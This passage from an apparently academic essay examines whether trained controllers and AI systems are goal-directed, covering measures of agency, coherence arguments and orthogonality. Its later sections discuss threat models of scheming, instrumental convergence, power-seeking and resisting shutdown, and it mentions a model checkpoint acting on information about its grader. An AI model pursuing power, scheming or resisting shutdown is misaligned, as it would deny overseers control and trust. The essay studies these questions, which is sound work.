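For the device, the observer starts with no idea which move the rule prescribes and gives "straight ahead" a probability of 1/4. After $n$ such steps, the probability of another is $(n+1)/(n+4)$. The ten steps together score

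$$\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{2}{5}\times\frac{3}{6}\times\dots\times\frac{10}{13} = \frac{6}{1716} \approx 0.0035$$

The probability of an agent is then

$$\frac{1/44}{1/44 + 6/1716} \approx 87\%$$

Now place the balloons around the middle of the path, so that the walker approaches each of them for five steps and moves away for the other five. Each goal now has to explain five mistakes, and each mistake could have been any of three wrong moves. The score for every goal falls to

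$$\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{5}\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^5\,\varepsilon^5\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{243}\times\frac{1}{2772} \approx 0.0000015$$

The device's score stays the same, and the probability that the system is an agent drops to 0.04%. Both calculations assume that exactly one move is best at each step, and that the device's last move and the view ahead do not change over the ten steps.

The 87% depends on the observer's assumptions as well as on the path. Orseau's device may follow any mixture of the four moves, so its probability is spread over many possible paths. If the device instead had one preferred move and an unknown error rate, its score would also be about 1/44, and the odds would be even. Ten steps in a line are therefore weak evidence of a goal to an observer who already considers "keep going" a likely rule.

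Longer paths gave clearer results in the paper's own tests. The odds were about 940 to 1 in favor of an agent when the path led straight to a balloon, and overwhelmingly in favor of a device when it ran in circles. A system that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach by accident. A system that headed for one balloon and then turned toward another counted as an agent if the observer allowed goals to change on the way, and as a device otherwise.

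Few of the controllers in the earlier cases are small enough for this calculation, but the reasoning behind it still applies. Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artifact that supports the intentional stance, and Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case. "Heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally short and predict the same behavior. Their other example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays well even without the program's search through future moves. A mechanical description of this network is a long list of weights, but the goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state. The same reasoning can therefore strongly favor describing a purely reactive network by its goal, as it does for the networks in the walking robot and the racing drone.

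The comparison of lengths favors goals, though. An observer can predict behavior from a goal only by adding a model of the world and a method for finding good actions, and Orseau and colleagues don't count that method in the length of an agent description. A device description could include the method too, in the form "run this search with this goal". In the most general version of their theory, they note that rewriting an agent as a device adds at most the length of such a program. Short goals can also leave out a lot. From "match the commanded velocity", an observer can predict roughly where SWAQ, the stair-climbing robot, will go, but predicting where it puts its feet would probably require many of the 19 reward terms and a simulator.

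### When actions have different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a definition based only on what a system actually does might count a rock as an agent, because a rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the flow. They also object that if a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, no goal can be a shorter description than the choice itself.

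Their own definition of an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock would not change its size if the pipe were wider, but a company would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

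$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

Suppose the experimenters change the ice so that the mouse ends up on its chosen side only a quarter of the time. The mouse now succeeds with probability 0.30 if it chooses right and 0.70 if it chooses left. A mouse that wants cheese and knows about the ice switches to the left, but a mouse with a habit of going right does not.

Similar experiments distinguish ends from means. If the experimenters hand out cheese regardless of where the mouse is, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

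The mouse has to know about the change, and Kenton and colleagues let it learn this from repeated trials. The devaluation test also requires the animal to know what changed, but the sick rat learned that an outcome had lost its value, while the mouse learns that its actions lead to different outcomes.

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room, which is the same change as swapping the thermostat's wires. An existing thermostat doesn't adapt to this change, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Likewise, a reinforcement learning training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the frozen policy in general is not. They conclude that simple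 agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

Training may even involve two agents. Many of these controllers learned with a critic, and Kenton and colleagues model such a system as a critic whose objective is to predict reward accurately and a policy whose objective is to choose actions the critic rates highly. If the world changes, only the critic responds directly, and the policy responds once the critic's ratings have changed. A diagram that shows the critic as the only agent leads to the wrong conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence the world, because the critic's objective is only to predict accurately. A less detailed diagram can correctly show the pair as one agent that pursues reward.

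Controllers with memory are harder to classify. After hitting a step, SWAQ moves differently even when its current sensor readings are the same as before. Whether it has adapted its policy depends on what "policy" means. The rule that maps the whole history of readings to an action is frozen, but the rule that maps the current reading to an action has changed in response to what the robot's movements do on this terrain. The words "in general" in Kenton's verdict allow for such a controller, but only for the kinds of change that its memory can handle.

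To pass, a controller must act differently in the same situation because its actions now have different effects. Succeeding in a changed world is not enough. The trained racing policy flew through every gate on a drone with unfamiliar aerodynamics, but it has no memory, so it can't have adapted to them. It responded to wherever the drone was by the same rule as before.

Some planners also fail, like the thermostat with an outdated equation. If a propeller weakens and nobody updates the drone's model of its physics, its model predictive controller keeps choosing actions suited to an undamaged drone. Someone could update the model, but it is debatable whether that counts as giving the controller information or redesigning it. Retraining a policy raises the same question, and in that case Kenton and colleagues count the training process as part of the agent.

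### A number for goal-directedness

Kenton's test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to Dennett's standard and measure how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than chance does. For a single choice among $n$ actions, they first ask what a pursuer of some utility function $U$ would do in situation $s$. To avoid assuming that it is perfectly competent, they use the most random behavior that still achieves a given average utility, which has the form

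$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,U(s,a)}$$

Here $U(s,a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the best action becomes nearly certain. The score is

$$\max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

where the average is over the situations that the system meets and the actions it takes.

A mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best prediction also gives the correct side a probability of 0.8. Its average log-probability is $0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 = -0.50$, compared with $\log 0.5 = -0.69$ for a coin flip. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores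 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure allows negative values of $\beta$ and so counts consistent avoidance as equally strong evidence of goal-directedness.

To apply this measure, one must run different policies in the environment and record the results, so a video of a robot is not enough. For the robots trained in simulation, the simulator is a suitable environment, but MacDermott and colleagues warn that the computation may be intractable for problems with many dimensions. Their experiments used a grid of 40 squares.

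The score also depends on which variables the goal is allowed to concern. If these include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, much as the frozen thermostat was optimal for a cost function that only restated its rule. If they leave out what the system is pursuing, the score is misleadingly low. The walking robot would look erratic to an observer who measured only its speed, because it sometimes walks and sometimes stands still. MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction among the variables for systems that receive one. The instruction would be the commanded velocity for the walking robot and the list of numbers $z$ that encodes the task for BFM-Zero.

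They also prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through some earlier variable, it is at least as goal-directed toward that variable as toward the outcome. For example, if a drone's commands over the next second can affect its finishing time only through its state at the end of that second, the commands must be at least as goal-directed toward that state as toward finishing early. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal without watching the whole race, but can't tell from the score which of the two is the ultimate goal.

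The score also depends on the conditions of measurement. In CoinRun's training levels, for example, "get the coin" would predict the network's actions as well as "reach the right-hand end". MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like Kenton's could help separate true goals from ones that only happen to fit.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose rating a policy by how much more likely it is to come from optimizing a randomly chosen reward than from choosing a policy at random. They trained classifiers to estimate this in small artificial environments. In the more demanding version, only a few states had rewards.

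### Internal states as beliefs

An engineer who can inspect a controller's internal states can check whether they can be interpreted as beliefs. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) set two requirements for such an interpretation. First, each internal state must correspond to a probability distribution over the hidden states of some world, and the distribution must change exactly according to Bayes' rule when a new input arrives. Second, the system's actions must be optimal for some goal, given those beliefs. They define an agent as a system together with an interpretation that meets both requirements.

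The recurrent network that played the slot machine could pass, if it tracked the odds that the arms had swapped and always chose the better arm. But a thermostat that stores only its latest reading also passes, apart from technicalities such as rounding. We can interpret the stored number as certainty that the room is that many degrees too warm. The push of $-0.618x$ is then optimal for the original cost function in a world where pushes have their normal effect.

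The thermostat still meets Biehl and Virgo's definition after the electrician has swapped the wires and it overheats the room. They require an agent's beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily true, so it counts as a rational agent with a false belief about its wiring. Kenton's team would not count it as an agent, because it fails to adapt to the swap. Both verdicts follow from their definitions, and the overheating alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

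The definition also requires exact updating, so it excludes a trained network that only approximates Bayes' rule, unless someone finds a different imagined world for which the network's updates are exact. SWAQ's memory may estimate the terrain very well even if its updates are not exact for any imagined world.

### Agency from a history of learning

Reinforcement learning researchers routinely call the systems they train "agents", and Butlin (2022) defends the practice in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that behavior counts as action only if learning has connected it to an internal state that carries information about the world. For example, a bird that eats a red pellet and likes it then learns to peck whenever its visual system enters the state that goes with red pellets. It learns this partly because that state goes with red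 pellets, so on Dretske's view the content of the state helps explain the pecking. An ordinary thermostat also has an internal state that goes with cold rooms and turns on the heating, but the thermostat does not act, because a designer made the connection.

Dretske also distinguished what triggers a behavior from what structured the system so that the trigger has this effect. When SWAQ's foot hits a step, the collision triggers a higher lift. The reward for similar movements in simulation explains why a collision leads to a lift rather than something else. The reward function therefore helps explain what the robot does, even after engineers have deleted it.

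Butlin considers Dretske's conditions too weak because AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, satisfies them. It learned to answer "panda" when its internal activity matches a pattern associated with pandas, yet labeling pictures doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal. AlexNet was trained on pictures labeled with the correct answers, and its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, actions affect later inputs, and an action that brings no immediate reward can be worth learning because it makes a later one possible. Butlin therefore adds that the learning process must be sensitive to this instrumental value.

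The updates that trained the walking robot credit each action with the rewards that follow. Butlin judges agency by how a system came to act as it does, so a policy with frozen weights still counts as an agent because its outputs result from the right kind of learning. Kenton's team asked what the policy would do next if the world changed, and concluded that a frozen policy is not an agent.

This emphasis on history has odd results. The thermostat is an agent if reinforcement learning set its gain, but not if an engineer calculated almost the same number. The definition also excludes planners whose models came entirely from their programmers, such as the drone's model predictive control. Butlin accepts that a network trained by imitation to copy everything a reinforcement learner does would similarly not be an agent. Butlin doesn't look only at what happens in the moment because AlexNet and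 a network trained to play Atari games both do little reasoning before they respond, yet they respond as they do for very different reasons.

Butlin's definition doesn't help predict a controller's behavior, because two thermostats with the same gain behave identically in every test, whatever their histories. It does specify what would count as success or failure for a system. A heart has a function, so it can malfunction, but in Butlin's view only systems with the right history of learning or selection have goals. These goals are close to the training reward, so the CoinRun network that runs past the coin is presumably failing by this standard, even though "go right" better predicts its behavior. Butlin also states that having goals in this sense doesn't distinguish goal-directed behavior from habit, so a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants can still be an agent.

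Alex Turner wants researchers to stop calling trained networks agents and to say "policy" instead. Turner compares calling a network an agent to a detective calling a suspect the criminal. Researchers already used the word "agent" in the 1990s, before deep learning, so it can't reflect any discovery about what training produces in large networks. Turner would be willing to call a policy's computation agentic if it plans toward a goal internally, but only after someone has found out how it works. Still, Turner leans toward thinking that reinforcement learning can turn a pretrained model's abilities to the pursuit of goals.

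Butlin's definition doesn't fully answer this complaint. Most trained policies count as agents under it, but readers will often assume that an agent also plans, which the definition doesn't require. The word "policy" avoids that assumption but can be ambiguous. AlphaGo's policy network is only one part of a program that also searches, and the whole program is a policy too in the textbook sense.

### Predicting what an action will bring about

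Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He also argues that those which use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) goes further and treats the ability to model the outcomes of possible actions as the essential property of every agent.

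The Sokoban network is the best candidate for an agent among the learned controllers, since it learned by reinforcement and builds routes before it moves. The racing drone whose last layer is a solver also learned by reinforcement, but it looks ahead using a physics model that engineers supplied.

Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* that a human body has to anticipate, because it has many possible movements, slow feedback and a changing environment. They are replying to radical enactivists, philosophers who hold that a person can chase and grasp a swirling leaf without representing it. In models based on reinforcement learning, the body anticipates using estimates of value and *forward models*, which predict what will follow an action. These represent what could happen and how good it would be, in order to guide action rather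 than to describe the world accurately.

The robots in use lack much of this machinery, because the critics and SWAQ's decoder stayed on the training computer. Rusanen and colleagues note that the feedback a robot receives from its environment may play only a causal role, without representing anything. Their argument fits a drone that plans in flight much better than a frozen walking policy, unless the policy has learned to make such predictions internally.

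Language models may have learned to do so. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B walk through grids toward a goal square. They argue that behavior alone doesn't reliably show whether a model has a goal, because a model that wanders may just lack the skill to reach it. They also probed the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of its own position and the goal, along with plans several steps long. The activity held more of the map and the longer plans before the model reasoned in writing than it did afterward, when it held mainly the next move.

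The model mostly behaved as one would expect of a system with the goal of reaching the square. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key first. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference. But when there was no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were toward the key. On grids with two equally short routes, it took the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than without a key. Adding a rule such as "move toward keys" would help an observer predict these detours better, and such a rule was also a plausible account of Langosco's key-collecting network.

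Arghal and colleagues found that the model's actions were broadly consistent with the decoded maps and plans. Bush's team had stronger evidence for the Sokoban network because they edited its plans.

### The cases side by side

The table applies four tests to the main cases. "No input" means nobody could signal the change to the controller without altering or retraining it, so a devaluation test would be uninformative. "Untested" in the last column means nobody has compared a goal with a rival rule, even where a goal seems to predict the behavior well.

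| Case | Responds to a change in an outcome's value | Responds to a change in its actions' effects | Predicts outcomes internally | A goal predicts better than a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen thermostat | No input | No | No | About equal |
| Walking robot (SWAQ) | No input | Partly, on terrain like that in training | Untested | Untested |
| Drone with tracking MPC | Yes, if someone edits its cost | Only if someone edits its model | Yes, by design | Yes |
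| Drone with trained policy | No input | No memory to adapt with | Untested | Untested |
| BFM-Zero | Yes, once a program recomputes $z$ | Small changes only | Untested | Untested |
| CoinRun network | No input | No memory to adapt with | Untested | About equal so far |
| Sokoban network | No input | Untested | Yes, it builds and repairs routes | In ordinary levels, but a rule did better in an artificial one |
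| Late o3 checkpoint | Yes for a finished task, untested for reward itself | Yes, for effects on reward | Untested | Yes, compared with a fixed habit |

The o3 checkpoint has entries in the first two columns because its experiment can be interpreted in two ways. It is a devaluation test if the outcome is a finished task, but if the outcome is reward, it is closer to Kenton's icy floor example, since only the way to earn reward changed. The new belief came from further training on documents, but no reward in that training favored the new behavior.

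An objective shaped every controller before anyone used it, through an engineer's calculation or design, or through a training reward. If the objective or the effects of actions had been different, the designers or the training process would normally have produced a different controller. So even the frozen thermostat responds to both kinds of change when considered together with the process that made it. But four of the trained networks, considered on their own, have no input that could convey a change in an outcome's value.

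The cases differ most in how the controller can receive new information about an outcome, from another round of training for the walking robot to ordinary text for the o3 checkpoint. They also differ in whether any part of the controller predicts outcomes, and a controller that does so can't always take in new information more easily. The Sokoban network plans its moves but has no input for a new objective, while the o3 checkpoint acts on new information about its grader, whether or not it predicts outcomes.

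## What the cases imply for rational-agent models and the orthogonality thesis

An observer can use the rational-agent model without deciding whether a controller is an agent. For a trained controller, the training reward is the natural utility function to try, and the cases show fairly clearly when it correctly predicts the controller's action.

### Predicting a frozen policy from its reward

If training succeeded, predicting a controller's behavior from its reward works well in conditions like those of training. Someone who knows only that engineers rewarded a humanoid for matching a commanded speed and staying upright can predict that it will speed up when the command rises and step quickly when shoved. They don't need to inspect its weights, and the same short description covers millions of situations.

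Even then, the observer has to ask which rule would have scored best on average in training, given the inputs the controller had. Suppose engineers train the thermostat without memory on equal numbers of houses with weak and strong heating and cooling units, for which the best gains were 0.781 and 0.414 respectively. The best single gain for the mixture is about 0.56, so a well-trained frozen thermostat uses that gain in every house.

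This way of asking the question also covers changes in costs and effects. If the energy price rose tenfold or the wires were swapped, a maximizer with up-to-date information would change its pushes. The frozen thermostat would still follow $u = -0.618x$, which would still be the rule that scored best in training.

The question has no answer when two cues that always appeared together in training are later separated. In CoinRun, going to the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same points in training, so to predict what the network would do when the coin was elsewhere, an observer would also have needed to know which rule a network learns more easily. The rational-agent model doesn't include that information.

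### Whether coherence makes advanced systems maximize utility

More advanced systems might fit the rational-agent model better. According to *coherence arguments*, they must, because a system that doesn't maximize expected utility can be led into guaranteed losses. Suppose a purchasing program would pay a cent each time to swap steel for copper, copper for tin, or tin for steel. Anyone could make all three trades with it, collect three cents and leave it with the steel it started with.

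The mathematical support usually comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If someone's choices between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, those choices maximize the expected value of some utility function. Proponents argue that a highly capable system will avoid needless losses, so its choices will satisfy the conditions. They conclude that it will be a utility maximizer, with all the tendencies that people fear in one.

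Rohin Shah attacked the last step in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, on the grounds that any behavior at all maximizes some utility function. Take a policy $\pi$ and let $h$ be a complete history of the world. Define

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ would take} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Following $\pi$ guarantees a utility of 1, the maximum. We can define such a function for a robot that only twitches, and for the purchasing program, which on this account values going around the circle. The cost $(u + 0.618x)^2$ was likewise fitted to the thermostat's behavior, which was optimal under that cost even while the thermostat overheated the room. Since every possible system maximizes *some* utility function, we can't infer anything from this fact about whether an advanced system will gather resources.

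Shah argues against inferring goals from intelligence alone, but separates this inference from the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed systems. That claim could be true for commercial reasons, regardless of what the theorem implies.

Defenders of coherence arguments reply that nobody had such contrived utility functions in mind. Training scores a delivery robot on its results, and a robot that walked in circles would waste energy and score badly, so training would eliminate a preference for circling. That seems right, but it relies on a premise about training that the theorem doesn't contain. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends a conclusion of about this strength, that systems are under pressure to become coherent, without claiming to prove that they will.

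The controllers show that when such a pressure comes from training, it removes only the losses that occur in training. SWAQ's reward penalized wasted torque on simulated stairs, so the robot climbs stairs without wasting much torque. Training didn't penalize inconsistency in situations the robot never met, and once its weights are frozen, the robot can't correct an inconsistency that an engineer finds later. A system that reviewed its own choices at run time could correct it, so Grace's force should act more strongly on planners than on reflexes.

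*There are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem shows that a system must maximize expected utility or else be liable to choose strategies that are worse than some available alternative. A system with gaps in its preferences can avoid such strategies without maximizing expected utility. Suppose it prefers a new laptop to a scratched one but has no preference between either laptop and a bicycle. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the bicycle would need the same utility as both laptops, while the laptops would need different utilities. A trader might try to get the system to swap the new laptop for the bicycle, and then the bicycle for the scratched laptop. The system can prevent this by refusing anything worse than what it has already given up.

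Even *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which named the orthogonality thesis, puts limited weight on arguments of this kind, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet a cunning bookmaker has little to lose from some incoherent beliefs and may save effort by keeping them.

Years later, Shah still held that the theorems don't establish goal-directedness, but had come to think that people will probably build goal-directed systems. This was partly because deep reinforcement learning had begun to look like a more plausible route to powerful AI than it had when Shah wrote the essay.

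### What a general agent must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals has a model of its environment encoded in its policy. The proof assumes competence rather than consistency or rationality, and the result holds for any architecture or training method.

The agent receives a goal as an input. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the workshop and then pressing a switch, or a choice between sequences, where completing either one is enough. A goal's *depth* is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth at most $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best achievable chance.

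A simplified example shows why this requires the agent to have information about probabilities. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. Researchers who don't know this figure tell the robot that it will push the door ten times. They say it will succeed if it presses a green button first and the door opens more than $k$ times, or if it presses a red button first and the door opens at most $k$ times.

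With $k = 6$, green wins 65% of the time. With $k = 7$, red wins 62% of the time. A robot that always makes the better bet therefore switches from green to red between 6 and 7, and from its choices alone the researchers can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time. A slightly worse robot might choose wrongly near the switching point, where the bets are almost equally good, but longer series of pushes make the estimate more precise.

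Richens and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that recovers the probability $P$ of any transition, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.22 at a depth of 11, 0.07 at 101 and 0.02 at 1,001. Because the bound shrinks as depth increases, an agent that often fails at very long tasks must still encode an accurate model, provided it fails only moderately more often than the best possible agent.

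At a depth of 1 the bound is useless. A second theorem shows that we can't infer any useful limits on the probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for goals it must meet immediately after its first action. If the agent presses the left button instead of the right one, we can infer that the left is more likely to work, but not whether it works 90% of the time or 9%.

The proof also assumes that the world has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, that its rules never change, and that the agent can observe its current state completely. In experiments with a random world of 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The algorithm still recovered a model with low average error as long as the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability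 and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything.

The theorem doesn't apply to a walking policy because the policy's only adjustable goal is a velocity, so nobody can ask it to reach the landing, turn around and come back down. This limit is more basic than its missing camera or its continuous joint angles. BFM-Zero accepts a far wider range of goals, but a reward computed from the current state can't specify one pose and then another, so people or other programs have to supply the order. Neither controller shows the flexibility needed to infer a model from the theorem, so the theorem leaves open whether they contain one.

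What "contain" means here needs care too. The thermostat again makes the point, although it is far too simple for the theorem. With the cost $x^2 + u^2$, the best gain $k$ for a unit of strength $b$ satisfies

$$b = \frac{1}{k} - k$$

An engineer who knows the cost function and reads a gain of 0.618 can calculate that the heating unit has a strength of 1. The gain therefore encodes a fact about the heating system, although the thermostat never predicts a temperature. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that their theorem proves a model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. "World model" is commonly used in this weak sense. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term surprisingly ambiguous and notes that even an action policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model.

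The result still counts against the strong reading of Rodney Brooks's program, in which robots could reach general intelligence by reacting to the world without modeling it. It is less useful for finding out whether an agent has goals. In the theorem, researchers supply the goal, and the proof recovers the model from that goal and the policy. An agent could have an excellent model of its world and no aim beyond its current instruction.

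### Three claims that people call orthogonality

Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis as a claim about possible agents, whose intelligence and final goals can vary almost independently. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a defense of the thesis, says that even "intelligence" has too many connotations and that a term like "efficiency" would be better.

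The orthogonality thesis contradicts the expectation that a sufficiently intelligent machine will become wise or kind by itself. Bostrom draws on David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate action, though the thesis doesn't depend on it. He allows exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

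People who cite reinforcement learning in support of the thesis often have one of three different claims in mind.

One claim associated with the orthogonality thesis is that engineers can aim training at almost any reward. The same learning algorithms produce robots that walk forward, walk backward, crouch or climb stairs, depending on the reward formula, and would presumably produce a robot that falls over if engineers rewarded falling. This supports the claim only within narrow limits, because all these rewards concern the robot's own body and give the learner frequent feedback.

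A learner can't learn from a reward it never encounters. Suppose a robot has four possible actions at each step and earns a point only for one particular sequence of 20 actions. A random sequence is right about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. SWAQ trained for about 590 million time steps, so a learner acting at random for that long would have roughly 1 chance in 1,900 of earning the point.

Bostrom expected a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, to be easier to give a machine than human values. But a goal that is easy to state can be hard to teach a reward-trained system. For example, SWAQ needed 19 reward terms for the goal "walk at this speed".

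Another claim is that a trained system can *hold* almost any goal. Successful training on many rewards doesn't establish this, because a policy can score well without any objective that operates at run time. CoinRun also shows that even a policy's predictive goal may differ from the reward. Bostrom recognized part of this problem, noting that motivations may need to be functionally integrated with an agent's decision processes before the agent really has them.

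Engineers can directly build a system with an exchangeable goal. In model predictive control, the same solver and physics model can optimize an objective for hovering, racing or ramming the gates. This is a small working example of orthogonality, though the choice of goals is limited in practice because no solver could minimize lap time itself in the milliseconds available. The example shows what a programmer can build, but not what reward training produces. Bostrom makes a similar distinction in a footnote, where he says the thesis concerns what is logically possible and doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy.

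Instrumental convergence is the claim that a capable system will pursue its goal by general means such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping its goal unchanged. This claim bears most directly on danger, and Bostrom presents it as a separate thesis from orthogonality. He applies it mainly to superintelligence because an agent is more likely to act on its reasons for using these means the better it recognizes them. An agent that can't easily obtain or use resources may find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort.

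Walking robots show only a faint form of self-preservation. Staying upright helps with almost any walking reward, and BFM-Zero keeps its balance under almost every task, but it learned to do so through training. A system that recognized the general value of staying in operation would also respond to threats it had never met, such as a low battery or an approaching technician. The robots discussed here have no input that could detect these threats.

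The success of reward training in robotics is evidence that engineers can shape skills with many reward formulas. It gives very little reason to expect either a stored goal or a general drive toward power.

### The deflationary argument

One can go further and argue that this kind of competence casts doubt on the picture of optimizers with arbitrary goals. Reward-trained controllers get robots up stairs and race drones, but they haven't been shown to have an objective at run time. If optimization in training reliably produced goal-pursuing minds, these controllers should be examples, since few systems have been trained on a more explicit objective. So a system isn't necessarily dangerous just because an optimizer produced it.

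*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) gives the most developed version for neural networks in general. It criticizes an argument for expecting *scheming*, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. The researcher Joe Carlsmith had argued in a report that a very wide range of goals would lead a system to scheme and still score well in training, whereas a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals. On this argument, training should be likely, other things equal, to produce a schemer.

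Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to arithmetic. There are 100 million problems that add two four-digit numbers, if leading zeros are allowed. Networks in one experiment trained on 992 of them and learned to add, even though almost every function that gets those 992 right gives wrong answers elsewhere. Counting functions would have led us to expect the networks to fail on new problems. Training evidently doesn't pick at random from everything that fits, so we can infer little about how likely a schemer is from the number of possible schemers.

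They then question whether a network contains goals that could be counted. On the view they call *goal realism*, a system has a goal stored in something like a slot and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. On their own view, *goal reductionism*, a network learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and "goal" is a label that people attach to the resulting pattern of behavior. They expect training to favor the heuristics because a network with a separate slot would have to retain information that is useless for its present task but might be useful for another goal, and would have to give up shortcuts that work only for the present task.

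Belrose and Pope think that even an explicit internal objective might not matter much. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many operation plans, a classifier estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They argue that more search would lead the system to plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than to blackmailing the hospital into canceling surgery. They conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

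Much of this fits the cases. The Sokoban network's objective seems to be part of its search, and no one has found it stored separately. The maze network's pulls toward cheese and toward the corner look more like two competing tendencies than one stored aim. The CoinRun network became far more reliable with randomly placed coins in only 2% of its levels, as one would expect if training has a helpful bias toward simple rules.

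The hospital example depends on a classifier that scores the text of a plan, so more search exploits quirks of the text. The program that steered BFM-Zero instead scored simulated physical results, and it found a way to press a door handle with a cube. A system is likely to pursue an inner objective creatively when it scores candidates by their predicted consequences and its predictions are good.

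Critics in the discussion of the essay also defended a more careful counting method, which counts settings of a network's weights. Simple functions correspond to more settings than complicated ones do, so this method correctly predicts that networks learn to add. One critic then argued that a system already capable of scheming could do well in training whatever its final goal was, so training would do little to shape that goal. The critic accepted that CoinRun-style policies are far less capable than this. The dispute is thus about systems that can reason about their own training, so evidence from a walking robot can't settle it.

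### Power-seeking as a property of policies

Goal reductionism does not affect arguments about behavior that make no claim about what a system represents. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made such an argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by asking which policies are optimal for most reward functions.

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a corridor, from which it can reach any of three rooms and stay there forever. Its objective is to maximize its long-run average reward, so the optimal policy is to go wherever the reward is highest. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the off state and the three rooms. The off state has the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the optimal policy avoids being switched off.

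"Most reward functions" has this sense throughout the paper. Turner and colleagues take any reward function, shuffle which states receive which rewards, and count the shuffled versions. They define the power of a state as the average optimal value attainable from it, after removing the reward for the state itself and rescaling:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

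Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the best achievable return from state $s$ under reward function $R$, and the average is over a distribution of reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2. A state with a choice of two rooms has a power of 2/3, and the corridor, with a choice of three, has a power of 3/4.

The theorems cover environments with finitely many states that the agent can observe fully, and they require certain symmetries. Roughly, one option must lead to a copy of everything another option leads to, and perhaps more. The theorems also apply to optimal policies, and the paper acknowledges that even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal. The time horizon also matters. If the agent cares only about its next reward and rewards are random, the corridor gains no advantage from leading to more rooms later.

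The argument does not require a policy to represent power, goals or itself. SWAQ is a small example. During its training, a fall ended the run and cut off all later reward, and the resulting policy avoids falls. Its weights encode the tendency that the theorem describes, even though the controller may well represent no goal at all.

The robot was trained in a simulator that contained falls but no off switch. Training could therefore neither favor nor discourage resistance to being switched off, so we can't conclude that the robot resists it. A policy learns to resist the threats included in its training, and it resists others only if they look similar enough.

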